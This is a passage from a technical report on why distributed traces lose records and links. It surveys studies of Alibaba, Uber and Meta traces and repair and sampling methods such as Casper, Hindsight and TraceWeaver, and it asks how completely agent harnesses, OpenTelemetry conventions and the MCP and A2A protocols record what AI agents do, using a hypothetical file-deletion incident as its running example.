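Service names sometimes resolve the ambiguity. If D had then called a service F, that call would also have the identifier 0.3.1.1, but its record would name D as the caller. B called D only once, so the call to F would have only one possible parent. Names would help less with agents, since a coordinator often starts several copies of the same sub-agent. If two copies shared an identifier and one of them deleted a file, the log would not show which set of instructions led to the deletion.

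Reusing an identifier gives it more rows than the format allows. The paper's table of faults lists these extra rows in 30.16% of the 2021 traces and 6.86% of the 2022 traces, but its text gives 42.18% for 2021.

### Small holes in large clusters

Most holes in Alibaba's data are small. Huye found that 58.28% of holes in the 2021 data and 70.58% in the 2022 data were a single missing call. Nine in ten were no longer than four calls in 2021 and three in 2022, and the longest was 17 calls in 2021 and 27 in 2022. The method counts each path separately, so one missing call with three surviving calls below it could count as three holes.

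A single missing call does little harm in Alibaba's traces because each call's identifier contains its whole chain of ancestors. If the log has call 0.2 from A to B and call 0.2.1.1 from C to D, the missing call 0.2.1 must have gone from B to C. When two calls in a row are missing, the identifiers still show how many there were, but not which service came between them. An ordinary OpenTelemetry span records only its immediate parent, so an orphan span doesn't show how many calls are missing above it. Huye proposes a remedy called bridges, which passes some of this ancestry along with each request.

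Damaged traces usually have more than one hole. The worst 1% of damaged traces each had at least 84 holes in Alibaba's 2021 data, 17 in its 2022 data and 193 at Uber. Uber had the smallest share of damaged traces but the most holes in its worst ones. Very large traces may account for some of Uber's high count.

The Alibaba figures also allow a rough estimate of coverage. In the 2021 sample, 30.47% of traces had lost at least one call from the middle of a chain. Those traces had lost an average of 10.7 such calls each, or about 3.3 per trace across the whole sample. After repair with Casper, a program that Huye and colleagues wrote to fill such gaps, the average trace had 33 calls. About 10% of calls were therefore missing, so coverage was at most around 90%, since the count excludes calls missing from the ends of chains.

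If each call had independently had a 10% chance of leaving a gap, and every trace had been 33 calls long, only about 3% of traces would have had no gaps. In fact about 70% had none, partly because losses cluster and partly because many traces are much shorter than the average. The published averages are not enough to separate the two effects.

Longer traces were also more likely to be damaged. The 2021 traces that needed no repair averaged 12 calls, compared with 33 for all traces after repair. Discarding damaged traces therefore biases the sample toward short, simple ones.

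### Paths that end early at Meta

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) gives a clearer view of where traces break off. It studied 6.5 million traces that Meta recorded on 21 December 2022, about 0.5% of that day's total. The traces came from three workloads: managing advertisements, fetching notifications, and ranking items such as the posts in a user's feed. The researchers chose important workloads partly because their services were more likely to pass context on correctly, so tracing elsewhere at Meta may have been worse.

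In Meta's system, a caller records each message it sends. If the receiving service leaves no record, the software that assembles the trace inserts a placeholder, which the paper calls an inferred service. The placeholder shows that a call took place, but the trace does not record what the service did next or which other services it called.

In the ranking workload, 80% of the paths that reached depth 3 ended in a placeholder, counting the first recorded service as depth 1. A path that stops at a database may be complete, because databases rarely call anything else, but the researchers could not identify any of these placeholders as databases. Most ranking traces were unaffected, since the average trace was only 2.3 levels deep. An average over all traces would therefore understate how poor the record is at deeper levels. In the storage incident, the path from the request to the deletion has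 five levels.

The paper gives three causes for paths that end early:

- **Rate limits.** Meta caps how much trace data it collects. The advertising workload, for example, sampled 0.01% of requests at random and stopped at 65 traces a second or 160 megabytes a minute.
- **Dropped records.** A service writes a record, but it never reaches the finished trace.
- **Uninstrumented services.** The service has no tracing code, so it never writes a record.

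The paper doesn't report how much each cause contributed, and a placeholder looks the same whatever the cause. The cause affects where an investigator can look for the missing evidence. A dropped record may survive on the machine that wrote it, but if a service has no tracing code, the investigator has to use another log, such as the database's own list of changes.

Meta's traces can also start deep inside a request and miss everything before that point, because each service can have its own sampling rules. Ranking traces always start this way, because Meta attached the sampling rule to the ranking service and not to the website that calls it. Such a trace could be complete from its first record onwards and still not include what the user asked for.

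Long pauses cause another kind of loss. Meta's software treats a trace as finished after a fixed period with no new records. It puts any later records in a separate group, and only the first group goes on to further analysis. If an agent waits an hour for a person's approval and then acts, the analysis could include the request for approval but leave out the action.

### Lost links in a 2025 snapshot

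*Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied lost links in the microservices behind a large short-video platform. The team, from TikTok and Douyin Vision, took a snapshot on 28 July 2025 and classified 673 of 1,133 services (59.4%) as having at least one point where work continued without its context. These points were typically custom queues, callbacks and background workers.

The team searched for calls that appeared to have no caller. This symptom is ambiguous, as it was for the worker in the storage incident. When the team inspected 1,088 of these calls from 73 services, it found four explanations:

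| Explanation | Share of inspected calls |
|---|---|
| No user request caused the call, or the programmers had detached it on purpose | 53.3% |
| A mismatch in configuration or in how long the context lasts | 20.2% |
| A real continuation of a request that had lost its context | 15.6% |
| A helper program without a service identity of its own made the call | 10.8% |

Most calls without a parent are legitimate, but about 170 are real breaks, so an auditor cannot identify broken links from a missing parent alone. The count of 673 services is based largely on missing parents, so it is less certain than the results of the hand inspection.

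The team replayed the same requests to a service and compared its behaviour with when it was idle, to tell the cases apart. Calls that appeared only during the replay were caused by the requests. This test suits ordinary software, which mostly behaves the same way when given the same requests. An agent may choose different tools the second time, so a replay would be weaker evidence of what caused a call in the original run.

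Backstitch is a system of AI agents that finds the code responsible for a break and repairs it. Over 112 days of systematic repair, the share of calls between services with a break that needed action fell from 20.12% to 8.55%. The measurement covered 26,136 calls, which together handled 1.42 billion successful queries a second. Dang and colleagues warn that new breaks can appear faster than engineers can fix them by hand. The median repair in a set of 20 took an engineer 90 minutes, not counting review and release.

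Because neither functional tests nor Huye's hole counts catch these breaks, a system could have few holes and still have many lost links.

### Why typical behaviour cannot fill the gaps

Huye tested whether Alibaba's services were consistent enough in their calls to fill gaps in the records with what usually happens. This method works if a service always calls the same set of other services, or if its possible sets never overlap. For example, if a service calls either A and B or C and D, a record of A without one of B implies that B's record is missing.

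The method fails when the sets overlap. Suppose a service sometimes checks permissions and reads a file, and sometimes also deletes the file. If only the records of the check and the read survive, they fit either set. In the 2021 data, 40.49% of calling services were unpredictable in this way, and they made 59.73% of all calls. In the 2022 data, only 3.92% were, but they made 39.31% of all calls.

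Meta's services were also only partly predictable. In each of the three workloads, between 72% and 82% of the calling services made the same set of calls more than half the time. But Huye and colleagues found that the average caller used 28 different sets in the advertising and notification workloads and 12 in the ranking workload. Most of the services that appeared only in the less common sets were one-offs. The caller's name poorly predicted how many calls it would make, or whether it would make them at the same time.

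Unusual events may also be the most likely to go missing. Huye argues that records probably disappear when a system is under strain, which is also when services behave abnormally. The surviving traces would then be unrepresentative of the missing ones. The datasets don't allow a direct test of this argument because they lack the missing records.

Guesses based on typical behaviour would most mislead an audit of rare events. If one run in a hundred deletes a file and an investigator fills every gap with the most common behaviour, the investigator would be right about the other 99 runs but miss every deletion.

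### What carries over to agents

All of these measurements come from web services that companies traced mainly to find slow or failing requests, so the percentages are poor estimates of loss in agent logs. The figures also can't be reliably adjusted for a system with a different load, because nobody outside Alibaba and Uber knows why those companies' records went missing.

Agent logs could be more complete than production traces. Even a company that runs thousands of agents handles far fewer than 1.42 billion events a second, so overload may be less common. A harness also needs most tool results for the model's next prompt, which is a reason to keep them at least until the run ends. Neither advantage applies to work done outside the harness, such as a queued job or a script that makes its own network requests.

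Other differences may make losses greater for agents. Agent runs can last for hours and include thousands of steps, and at Alibaba longer traces were more damaged. Agents also pause to wait for people or slow tools, which could split a trace in a system with an inactivity limit like Meta's. An agent's missing actions should also be harder to guess than those of a service that runs fixed code, because a model chooses each step from what it has just read.

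The findings about how links break probably apply best to agents, because agents depend on the same queues, callbacks and background workers. To test for such breaks in some services, Dang and colleagues added a test header to incoming requests and checked whether it was still there on outgoing calls. An agent operator could similarly send a marked task through a coordinator, its sub-agents and the job queue, and look for the mark in the file tool's log. This test would expose a worker that starts a new trace, but not an action that no program records.

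## Experiments on sampling, overloaded collectors and rebuilding traces

Huye could not establish why Alibaba's and Uber's records went missing, because the public datasets contain only the records that survived. In an experiment, researchers generate the traffic themselves, so they know how many records there should be and can raise the load until some disappear. They can also distinguish traces that a system was set not to keep from records that it should have kept but lost, even though the two look the same in a finished log.

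### Three ways to choose which traces to keep

Large websites sample their traces because full traces contain a lot of data. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023) report in *The Benefit of Hindsight* that one traced request at Facebook generates several megabytes of data, and that the company captures about a billion traces a day.

In head sampling, the tracing system gives each request a trace identifier when it arrives and decides at random whether to set its "sampled" flag. The flag travels with the request, and each program that handles the request records spans only if the flag is set. Most production systems use head sampling because it adds little overhead. Jaeger, an open-source tracing system, keeps 0.1% of requests by default. Google engineers described their company's tracing system, Dapper, in 2010. Zhang and colleagues cite Google's and Facebook's systems for rates as low as 0.001%,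 or one request in 100,000.

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace when the request starts, before anyone knows whether it will matter, so it loses rare events at the same rate as common ones. At a sampling rate of 0.001%, the chance of keeping both traces of the storage incident would be one in ten billion.

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace at the end. Every program records its spans and sends them to a collector, a server that groups them by trace identifier. The collector waits for late spans, for 30 seconds by default in OpenTelemetry, and then checks the assembled trace against rules such as "keep any trace with an error". This catches rare events that the rules describe, but it would probably miss the contract's deletion. The file tool did what the worker asked and reported success, so the trace would look normal.

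An operator could add a rule to keep every trace that includes a deletion. That would save trace T2, which holds the worker's job, but not T1, which holds the request and sub-agent B's part in it. Tail samplers evaluate each trace separately, and traces with different identifiers may go to different collectors. Even if the job had been part of T1, the collector would have evaluated T1 within the first minute, more than three minutes before the deletion.

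Retroactive sampling also records every request, but it leaves the records on the machines that made them. Zhang and colleagues built a system called Hindsight to do this, and compare it to a car's dashboard camera that saves its recent footage after a jolt. It works in four steps:

1. Each machine writes its trace data to a fixed block of memory, where new traces eventually overwrite old ones.
2. As a request moves between machines, it leaves a "breadcrumb" on each, which is the address of a neighbouring machine on its route.
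3. When a program notices a symptom, such as an error or an unusual delay, it fires a trigger that names the trace.
4. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs and asks each machine on the route to send its part of the trace.

Retroactive sampling misses events that no program recognises as a symptom, and events whose symptoms appear after the machines have overwritten the data.

### Hindsight under load

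Zhang and colleagues compared the three schemes on a test application with 93 services, whose call patterns they derived from Alibaba's traces. They randomly marked 1% of requests as the rare events to catch and raised the load up to 14,000 requests a second. A trace counted as captured only if every part of it arrived.

| Scheme | Marked traces captured whole | Highest reported traffic to the collector | Loss of peak throughput |
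|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | 1.4 MB/s | Very small |
| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests/s, 71% at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s | 14% |
| Tail sampling that waits for each span to be sent | About 78% at 6,000 requests/s | 72.2 MB/s | 42% |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | 2.6 MB/s | Under 3.5% |

Tail sampling failed long before the application did. At peak load it captured fewer marked traces than head sampling (1.44 a second against 1.64), because 98.8% of the traces it collected had parts missing. When a machine's queue of outgoing spans filled up, the machine dropped spans regardless of which trace they belonged to. Such losses ruin many traces at once, because a single missing span damages a trace.

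Hindsight can also run short of capacity, but its machines then drop the same traces without communicating, because each computes a trace's priority from its identifier by the same formula. The team tested Hindsight under overload, using a faulty trigger that fired on half of all requests and a tight limit on how much data each machine could send. Hindsight dropped many of the faulty trigger's traces but still captured nearly all the traces from two other triggers, which fired on 0.1% and 1% of requests.

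The main weakness of the design is that it keeps data only briefly, and a trace stays whole only until the first machine involved discards its part. In the 93-service comparison, the trigger fired as soon as a marked request finished. When the team delayed triggers with a 100-megabyte buffer, more than 90% of traces were still whole after 3 seconds, but fewer than 20% were after 6.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the default 1-gigabyte buffer holds about a minute of data. In a stress test that generated 330 megabytes of trace data a second, it held only 5.2 seconds.

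A minute of buffered records would not have been enough in the storage incident. If any deletion fired a trigger, the coordinator would have started searching at 10:04:32 for records that sub-agent B's machine wrote at 10:00:09, more than four minutes earlier. It would also have had no breadcrumb to follow, because the job carried no context. The time limit is easier to fix than the missing breadcrumb. If a machine's agents wrote 100 kilobytes of records a second, the same buffer would hold more than two hours of data. But a customer may not notice a missing contract for weeks, and no buffer of this kind keeps records that long.

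Hindsight has two features that a tail sampler lacks. A trigger can save other traces along with the one that showed the symptom. In an experiment on a file system, ten deliberately slow requests made later requests wait in the queue. Hindsight then saved the traces of all ten, along with 17 from requests that had not caused the delay. An agent operator could use this feature to save the runs of every agent that used a shared tool just before a harmful call, though those runs did not necessarily cause the harm. Hindsight's buffer also survives a crash of the application, because a separate program on the same machine manages it, but the data is lost if the machine itself fails.

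VictoriaMetrics (2026), a company that makes monitoring software, presented a version of retroactive sampling for OpenTelemetry and reported that, in its own tests, it used much less network traffic, processor time and memory than tail sampling. *Tracezip* (2025) instead compresses spans on the machine that creates them, so that an operator can send more of them. It argues that the value of a trace is unpredictable, so even a sampler trained to pick out unusual traces will miss important ones. This argument against sampling is especially strong for audits.

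Many agent operators may not need to sample. If a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and each produces 5 megabytes of records, it stores 50 gigabytes a day, which is a modest amount for a business of that size. The volume becomes a problem when the log also has to cover what programs do outside the harness.

### What it costs to record everything

An operating system can record actions that a harness does not log. A program makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or sends data over a network. An audit system that logs these calls would record all 200 network requests made by a script that the harness logged as a single command.

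Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, measured how many such events existing audit systems lose. They used two simple programs, one that imitates a mail server and one that repeatedly starts another program. They knew in advance which system calls each would make, so they could measure coverage directly, which nobody can do with Alibaba's data.

On the mail-server test at full speed, the research system CamFlow lost about 66% of events and another, ProvBPF, lost about 98%. To check that speed was the cause, the team inserted pauses into the test programs. CamFlow captured everything only when the programs ran at between a sixteenth and an eighth of full speed. Sysdig, a widely used tool, captured everything only at about a third of full speed. Linux's own audit program, auditd, lost nothing, but it made the programs wait, so they ran five to eight times slower. CamFlow and ProvBPF ran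 inside a virtual machine and the other two did not, so the exact ranking is less certain than the general result.

These losses occurred with one program running on a small computer. Sekar and colleagues found that loss grows as more processor cores become busy, as happens when many agents work at once.

The logs were also large. A three-minute run of the mail-server test produced 9 gigabytes with sysdig, 26 with auditd and 41 with CamFlow. Even at a tenth of sysdig's rate, one machine would produce more than 400 gigabytes of logs a day.

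Much of this overhead came from poor engineering. The team's own system, eAudit, attaches small, safety-checked programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its compact encoding makes its logs about a tenth the size of other systems' logs, and its two levels of buffers keep processor cores from competing to write to the same buffer. eAudit added 4.5% overhead on the tests that had slowed auditd so badly, and it lost no data at peak loads that made the best earlier systems lose more than 90%.

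Another approach is to give the logging software more processor time when it needs it. An operating system's scheduler decides which program runs next, and ordinary schedulers do not check whether the log is falling behind. *Rethinking Provenance Completeness with a Learning-Based Linux Scheduler* (2025) presents Aegis, a scheduler that learns by trial and error how much time the logging software needs. In tests, logs were significantly more complete under Aegis, with reasonable overhead, and in some cases the whole workload finished sooner than under Linux's default scheduler.

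Auditd and the tail sampler that waited for each span both lost fewer records by delaying the work being recorded. Such delays are bad for a busy website but could suit agents well. If saving a record takes 5 milliseconds and the model call before it takes 5 seconds, waiting for the record adds 0.1% to the time. If a harness made each tool call wait until its record was safe, an overloaded log would slow the agent down instead of losing records.

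System-call logs have a different gap, which better engineering does not close. They record programs and files, but not prompts or instructions. In the storage incident, the operating system would attribute the deletion to the file tool, whichever agent had requested it. To identify that agent, an investigator would still need a link between the file tool's actions and the agents' records.

### Repairing a trace from redundant fields

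A log may still contain enough information to restore a missing link. Casper, the repair program for Alibaba's traces, relies on redundant information in the data. Each call's number contains the numbers of all its ancestors, and each record names both the calling service and the called one.

Casper works downwards from the top of a trace. If a call's parent is missing, Casper removes the last part of the call's number, adds a call with the shortened number, and repeats this until it reaches a call in the log. It then fills in the service names from the records on either side of the gap.

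When several calls share a number, such as the 0.3.1 that service B used three times in the earlier example, Casper first works out how many calls there are. Four records from B to C, for instance, imply at least two two-way calls. Casper then gives each call a distinct number and uses service names to place what it can further down the trace, such as the call from D to F. The message to E still has two possible parents, so Casper deletes it and everything below it from the rebuilt trace.

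Huye tested Casper on the random samples of Alibaba's traces described earlier:

| Dataset | Complete shape before repair | Complete shape after repair | Share of incomplete traces repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58.32% | 83.82% | 61% |
| 2022 | 86.42% | 98.6% | 90% |

A trace counts as complete here if Casper leaves no calls unplaced. This is a weaker test than matching what happened, and Huye had no undamaged traces to compare with the repaired ones. Like Huye's hole counts, Casper can't detect calls missing from the end of a path, which is often where the most harmful action in an incident occurs, as the contract's deletion did. A repaired trace could therefore look complete and still omit the event under investigation.

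How an analyst handles damaged traces also changes the results. In the 2021 sample, traces averaged 33.1 calls after Casper's repairs, 29.1 when built by following Alibaba's specification without checking for faults, and 15.5 when each path was cut at its first fault.

Casper deletes calls that it can't place, which makes sense for statistics because a wrong link could distort the results. In an audit, deleting them would discard evidence. An investigator should keep the message to E and note that either of C's two calls could have caused it, which still rules out every other call in the trace as the cause.

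Casper depends on Alibaba's unusual format. OpenTelemetry spans record only their parents, so an agent log in OpenTelemetry format would contain almost no information that Casper could use.

### Estimating links from timing

Some programs never pass context along, often because they are old or another company owns the code. In *TraceWeaver*, Ashok, Harsh and colleagues (2024) tried to work out which request caused which by watching only the traffic in and out of each service.

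TraceWeaver first has to determine which other services each service calls, and in what order. It does this in a test environment by replaying one request at a time, so the cause of each call is clear. It also deliberately delays some calls. If delaying the call to B also delays the call to C, then C has to wait for B.

In live traffic, TraceWeaver lists the requests that could have caused each outgoing call. A request qualifies only if it arrived before the call went out and was answered after the call finished. When several requests qualify, TraceWeaver compares the delays with the service's usual ones.

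The average delay can be calculated without knowing which request caused which call, because it is the same for every pairing. Suppose two requests arrive at 0 and 10 milliseconds, and two calls go out at 12 and 14. The delays are either 12 and 4 or 14 and 2, and the average is 8 either way. TraceWeaver starts from the average and a rough estimate of the spread, finds the most likely pairing, uses that pairing to improve its estimate of the delays, and repeats. It considers many requests together so that it never assigns one call to two causes.

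In the example, the delays of 12 and 4 are closer to the average, so that pairing wins. If delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 milliseconds, the ratio of the two pairings' likelihoods is

e^((6² + 6² − 4² − 4²) / (2 × 4²)) = e^1.25 ≈ 3.5

The chosen pairing is 3.5 times as likely as the other, which leaves a 22% chance that it is wrong.

Ashok and colleagues tested TraceWeaver on three small applications while Jaeger recorded the true links. TraceWeaver rebuilt 93% of traces correctly, and the next best method rebuilt 70%. One of the other methods is based on the assumption that each thread finishes one request before it starts the next. It was about 80% accurate at low load, but its accuracy fell quickly as more requests ran at once. TraceWeaver's accuracy fell more slowly.

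The team also used traces from Alibaba's 15 most common call patterns. Alibaba had kept only 0.5% of its traces, so the remaining requests were far apart and easy to match. To make the task harder, the team shortened the gaps between requests by factors of up to 15,000 but left the delays within each service unchanged. They report that accuracy was 80% to 99% under high loads and fell further as they pushed the method towards its breaking point.

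TraceWeaver can also indicate where its results are least reliable. For each service, it reports how often it could not use its top-ranked option, and this score had a correlation of 0.89 with the true accuracy. However, the score covers a whole service, and an investigator would need one for the particular link in dispute.

Other researchers are less confident about the approach. In *ChainScope*, Hong, Castellano and colleagues (2026) rate TraceWeaver's accuracy as only "fair" and that of most systems that attach an identifier to the traffic as "good". Their own system, also rated "good", writes the identifier into network packets from inside the operating system. *FlowScope* reports that tracing tools that don't modify the application's code often produce distorted traces when requests overlap, especially in asynchronous programs. *CrossTrace* (2025) tries to match spans across threads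 as well as services.

Agents would be a hard case for TraceWeaver. It assumes that a service replies only after all the work it started has finished, but sub-agent B finished its call to the queue minutes before the worker began the job. It also assumes that the type of request largely determines which calls follow. Ashok and colleagues say that it can't yet handle services that choose their calls by processing the contents of a request, and an agent's model chooses calls this way. It doesn't handle retries either, and agents often retry when a tool returns an error.

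Even where the assumptions hold, the method suits averages better than individual cases. In one of the team's tests, an operator could tell whether a new version of a service pleased users more even though 10% of the links were wrong, because the errors did not hide the overall difference. But a single wrong link could lead an investigator to the wrong agent when trying to find out which one deleted a particular contract.

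### Carrying ancestry inside the request

Huye proposes bridges, which create redundancy before any spans are lost. Each service adds its span's identifier to a list in the request, and later spans store the list. If the spans in the middle disappear, a surviving span further down still identifies them. An overloaded collector can drop a span while the request carries on normally, so the list still reaches later services. The list is lost only if the request itself fails, in which case no calls would follow anyway.

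Long lists would slow requests down, so Huye designed three versions that carry different amounts of information:

- **Structural bridges** carry the exact identifiers of a span's ancestors, along with counters that show the order in which each parent's calls started and finished.
- **Call-graph bridges** replace the list with a Bloom filter, a short string of bits that can show whether an identifier is probably in a set. They also carry notes about where the path branched.
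- **Path bridges** carry only the filter. They reconnect a fragment to its nearest surviving ancestor but can misrepresent what lay between. If a worker's span vanished and two of its file deletions survived, the rebuilt trace would show two missing workers instead of one.

Only some spans, called checkpoints, need to store the information, which saves more space. When a collector runs short of memory, it drops the other spans first.

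A Bloom filter never misses an identifier it contains, but it sometimes reports a match for one it doesn't. Huye's prototype has a target false-match rate of 0.1%. An analyst may have to test many candidates, and testing 100 unrelated spans against one filter would give about a 10% chance of at least one false match. Structural bridges avoid this risk where they store exact identifiers, so they are the better choice for an audit that depends on one link.

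By February 2026, Huye had evaluated only the overhead of bridges. On a test application that imitates a social network, they added negligible delay until the application reached its limit, at about 750 requests a second. In artificial traces, call-graph bridges added an average of 31 to 52 bytes per span. Tests of how accurately bridges rebuild damaged traces were still in progress, so there was no accuracy figure to compare with Casper's.

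In the storage incident, a structural bridge would have covered the loss of record 6 if the job had carried context, because record 7 would have listed all its ancestors. The actual fault was that the harness put no context in the job, which a bridge would not have fixed. A bridge also cannot restore the last span on a path, because no later span carries its identifier. Huye notes that the services at the ends of paths, such as databases, are often the busiest and therefore the most likely to lose spans. A restored span is only a placeholder showing that an operation took place between two others, without the arguments it received or what it returned.

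### Recorded, proved and estimated links

Wang and colleagues' survey of agent tracing groups all links that an analyst infers afterwards into one class. An auditor should split that class in two, because Casper's links and TraceWeaver's links differ greatly in strength.

| Kind of link | What supports it | How it can be wrong | What the auditor should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The effect's record names its cause | The program passed on the wrong context, or somebody forged it | The original identifiers |
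| Proved | The surviving data allow only one cause | An assumption behind the proof is false | The data used and the assumptions |
| Estimated | One cause fits better than the others | One of the others was the real cause | Every candidate, with its probability |

A recorded link is not always the most reliable. When B reused a number at Alibaba, the recorded links were ambiguous, and Casper could correct some of them by comparing service names. A proof can also fail, because Casper assumes that every trace identifier is correct. A record with another trace's identifier could therefore lead it to a false conclusion.

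Suppose an investigator wants to know who queued the job that deleted the contract. If the harness had put sub-agent B's span identifier in the job, record 6 could list B's span as its cause, and the link would be recorded. If the job had no such identifier, but the queue's own log was complete and showed only one job that morning, the link would be proved, assuming no job could reach the worker by another route.

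Now suppose that the queue has no log and that another agent also queued a job, at 10:04:28. If jobs usually start about three seconds after an agent queues them, a method based on timing would attribute the job to the other agent, because sub-agent B's job had waited more than four minutes and such a long wait would seem very unlikely. Timing estimates favour ordinary explanations, so they are least reliable for unusual events, which most often need investigating.

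Uncertainty also builds up along a path. If three links are each 90% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the whole path has a 73% chance of being right. A diagram that draws every link the same way would hide this. Software that repairs traces should therefore label each link it adds and leave the original log unchanged.

An estimate can still help an investigator decide where to look for better evidence. If timing makes one agent the most likely source of a job, the investigator can read that agent's transcript first and look for the list of files the agent put on the queue. If the contract is on that list and no other agent's job included it, the investigator no longer has to rely on timing.

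## What agent software and published agent logs leave out

An investigator can learn which files sub-agent B put on the queue only if the harness saved the list. Whether it did depends partly on published conventions for what a record should contain and published protocols for the messages that agents and tools exchange. Most of the evidence an audit needs is optional under both.

### What a valid record may omit

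OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of the fields in a record so that different monitoring programs can read it. The conventions are still changing. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reported that the project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August. The database vendor Greptime (2026) found in May that the project had published no date for making them stable.

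OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a version that predates the move, sorts the fields for agent spans into levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; model provider |
| Required when available or applicable | Agent's name, identifier and version; model requested; conversation identifier |
| Recommended | Amount of text the model read and wrote; identifier of its response; why it stopped |
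| Opt-in | The model's standing instructions; the chat history it received |

A span for sub-agent B could therefore follow the conventions exactly and leave out both B's instructions and the file listing it had read.

Logs of searches have the same gap. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes both the search query and the documents found opt-in. Even an operator who opts in may store only an identifier and a relevance score for each document, because the format requires nothing more. If somebody later edits a document, such a log won't show what the agent read.

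The conventions also have fields for a tool call's arguments and result, but Wang describes content capture in general as opt-in, because prompts and outputs often contain personal or business data. TrueFoundry's gateway has a setting that removes inputs and outputs from the spans it exports but keeps the timings. Without arguments, record 7 would show that the file tool ran at 10:04:32 but not which file it deleted.

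The conventions also leave out who authorised the work. An agent's name, identifier and version show which software ran, but not who allowed it to act or within what limits, as a TinyFish commentary points out. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents on the Kubernetes platform, would put the delegating user's identifier in "baggage", a set of labels sent with the trace context. The file tool's log could then record who asked for the clean-up, if every program on the way passed the baggage along. *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries*, a post on the software blog tianpan.co, warns that every service downstream can read baggage, so it suits identifiers better than sensitive content.

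OpenTelemetry tells existing tracing libraries to keep emitting their old fields by default, so a harness and a tool may record the same kind of event under different field names. An investigator who searches for only one name will then miss some records.

### What the protocols carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how a harness calls tools in other programs, known as servers. Its July 2026 version reserves three metadata fields in each request for OpenTelemetry trace context, including one for the traceparent value. These fields are optional, but a client that fills them in must use W3C's formats. A server must reject a request that lacks the protocol version, but a request without trace context is valid.

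The Model Context Protocol proposal behind this rule documents what some developers already did, so that others would not choose different field names and break traces between their programs. It did not require anyone to pass context along.

The same version phases out MCP's own logging feature. The list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that servers use OpenTelemetry or write to a local text stream instead. In the meantime, a server may send log messages to the harness only for requests that enable them. The server's own log can name the program that called the server, but that program supplies the name and the protocol doesn't verify it.

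Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing work from one agent to another, often at a different company. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates version 1.0 to March 2026. Earlier A2A guidance recommends that agents take part in distributed tracing and pass trace context in web headers. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, would reserve the same three fields as MCP, also as a recommendation.

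Trace context cannot show what a remote agent does not share. Ghumare explains that a caller using A2A sees the task's identifier and states, but not the remote agent's tools, memory or plan. For a quick request, the remote agent may reply with a single message instead of creating a task, so the caller doesn't get even a task identifier. If the coordinator had asked another company's agent to free up storage, the coordinator's log could show a completed task and no mention of the contract. Openlayer, a monitoring vendor, describes how both agents can send their spans to one system to produce a single trace, but the other company would have to share its agent's internal records.

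### Where agent runs lose their context

The protocols leave propagation to each program, so the chain can break wherever one program hands work to another. Bug fixes, documentation and the protocols' rules show how this happens at each kind of handoff.

When an agent makes several tool calls in parallel, each MCP request has its own identifier, but the identifier doesn't reliably show which run the request came from. MCP's specification only requires a request's identifier to differ from those of the same client's unanswered requests, so a client may reuse an identifier later, and two clients may use the same one at the same time. The connection doesn't identify the run either, because a client may send unrelated requests over it. Without trace context, the file tool may be unable to identify which of three sub-agents sharing a client sent a request.

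Background tasks and queues lose context in the ways described earlier. Tracing libraries can't supply the code to preserve it for every queue because the interfaces vary too much, according to tianpan.co's *The traceparent header your gateway dropped between LLM call and tool execution*.

A harness often runs a local MCP server as a subprocess, a separate program on the same machine, and exchanges text with it directly. This exchange has no web headers, so the trace context has to travel in each request's metadata. Under MCP's guidance, clients should not tie the life of the subprocess to one task. If the harness set the trace context only once, when the subprocess starts, the second task's calls would carry the first task's identifiers.

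A shell command has no MCP metadata. The harness could store the identifiers in an environment variable, a named value that a program inherits when it starts, but the command would have to read the variable and pass the identifiers on. A script that an agent has just written is unlikely to do that unless somebody told the agent to include that step.

Many companies route agent traffic through a gateway, a program that checks and forwards requests. According to tianpan.co, the gateway LiteLLM by default forwards only headers on an approved list, which does not include the trace context header, traceparent. Another gateway, Bifrost, reads the incoming trace context but leaves it out of its requests to model providers. Servers that run models can also break a trace. Llama Stack's *Propagate W3C trace context headers from clients* fixed a fault in which the server started its own root span instead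 of continuing the client's trace. IBM documents a gateway, ContextForge, that reads the trace context and passes it on to tool servers.

Losing trace context in a call to a tool breaks the link in the trace between the agent's decision and its effect. The loss does little harm in a call to an outside model provider, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't add their records to a customer's trace anyway.

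Tracing in remote tool servers depends on the libraries their developers use. Kludex (2026) proposed adding tracing to MCP's Python library in March 2026, but even with the change, the library records no spans until a user configures OpenTelemetry. For MCP's Ruby library, *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414* guarantees only that the trace fields pass through intact. It doesn't add OpenTelemetry, so a developer still has to write or install the code that creates spans.

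Sub-agents can lose the trace when another agent calls them. syn-zhu (2026) submitted a fix for this to kagent, software that runs agents on Kubernetes. To test it, syn-zhu sent A2A requests with a known traceparent value to a live system and checked what arrived in the trace store. According to tianpan.co, AutoGen runs its tool loop internally, so outside tracing may show an agent's entire run as a single span.

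Retries create records that look unrelated. If a connection breaks during an MCP call, the client has to resend the request under a new identifier, and that rule doesn't link the new request to the first. If the tool had already finished the first call, its log would show two requests, and an investigator couldn't tell from them whether the agent had decided to make the call twice or the harness had resent it.

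Resumed sessions are hard to link to their earlier calls for a similar reason. MCP's July version removed session identifiers, so a server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. After a pause, that handle may be the only evidence connecting a new call to earlier ones, and a harness that doesn't log arguments would lose it. OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier could connect the calls instead, but only if the harness has one to record.

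### Counting root spans

Many of these breaks create extra roots, which an operator can count. tianpan.co suggests counting the root spans in each session over five minutes. A healthy run should have one root per turn, meaning one for each request from the user. Every lost link splits off another piece with its own root. If all spans carry the session identifier and none are missing, then

lost links = root spans − turns

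Four roots in one turn therefore mean three lost links. The post concludes that at least three boundaries are broken, but one faulty queue could lose all three links if the agent used it three times.

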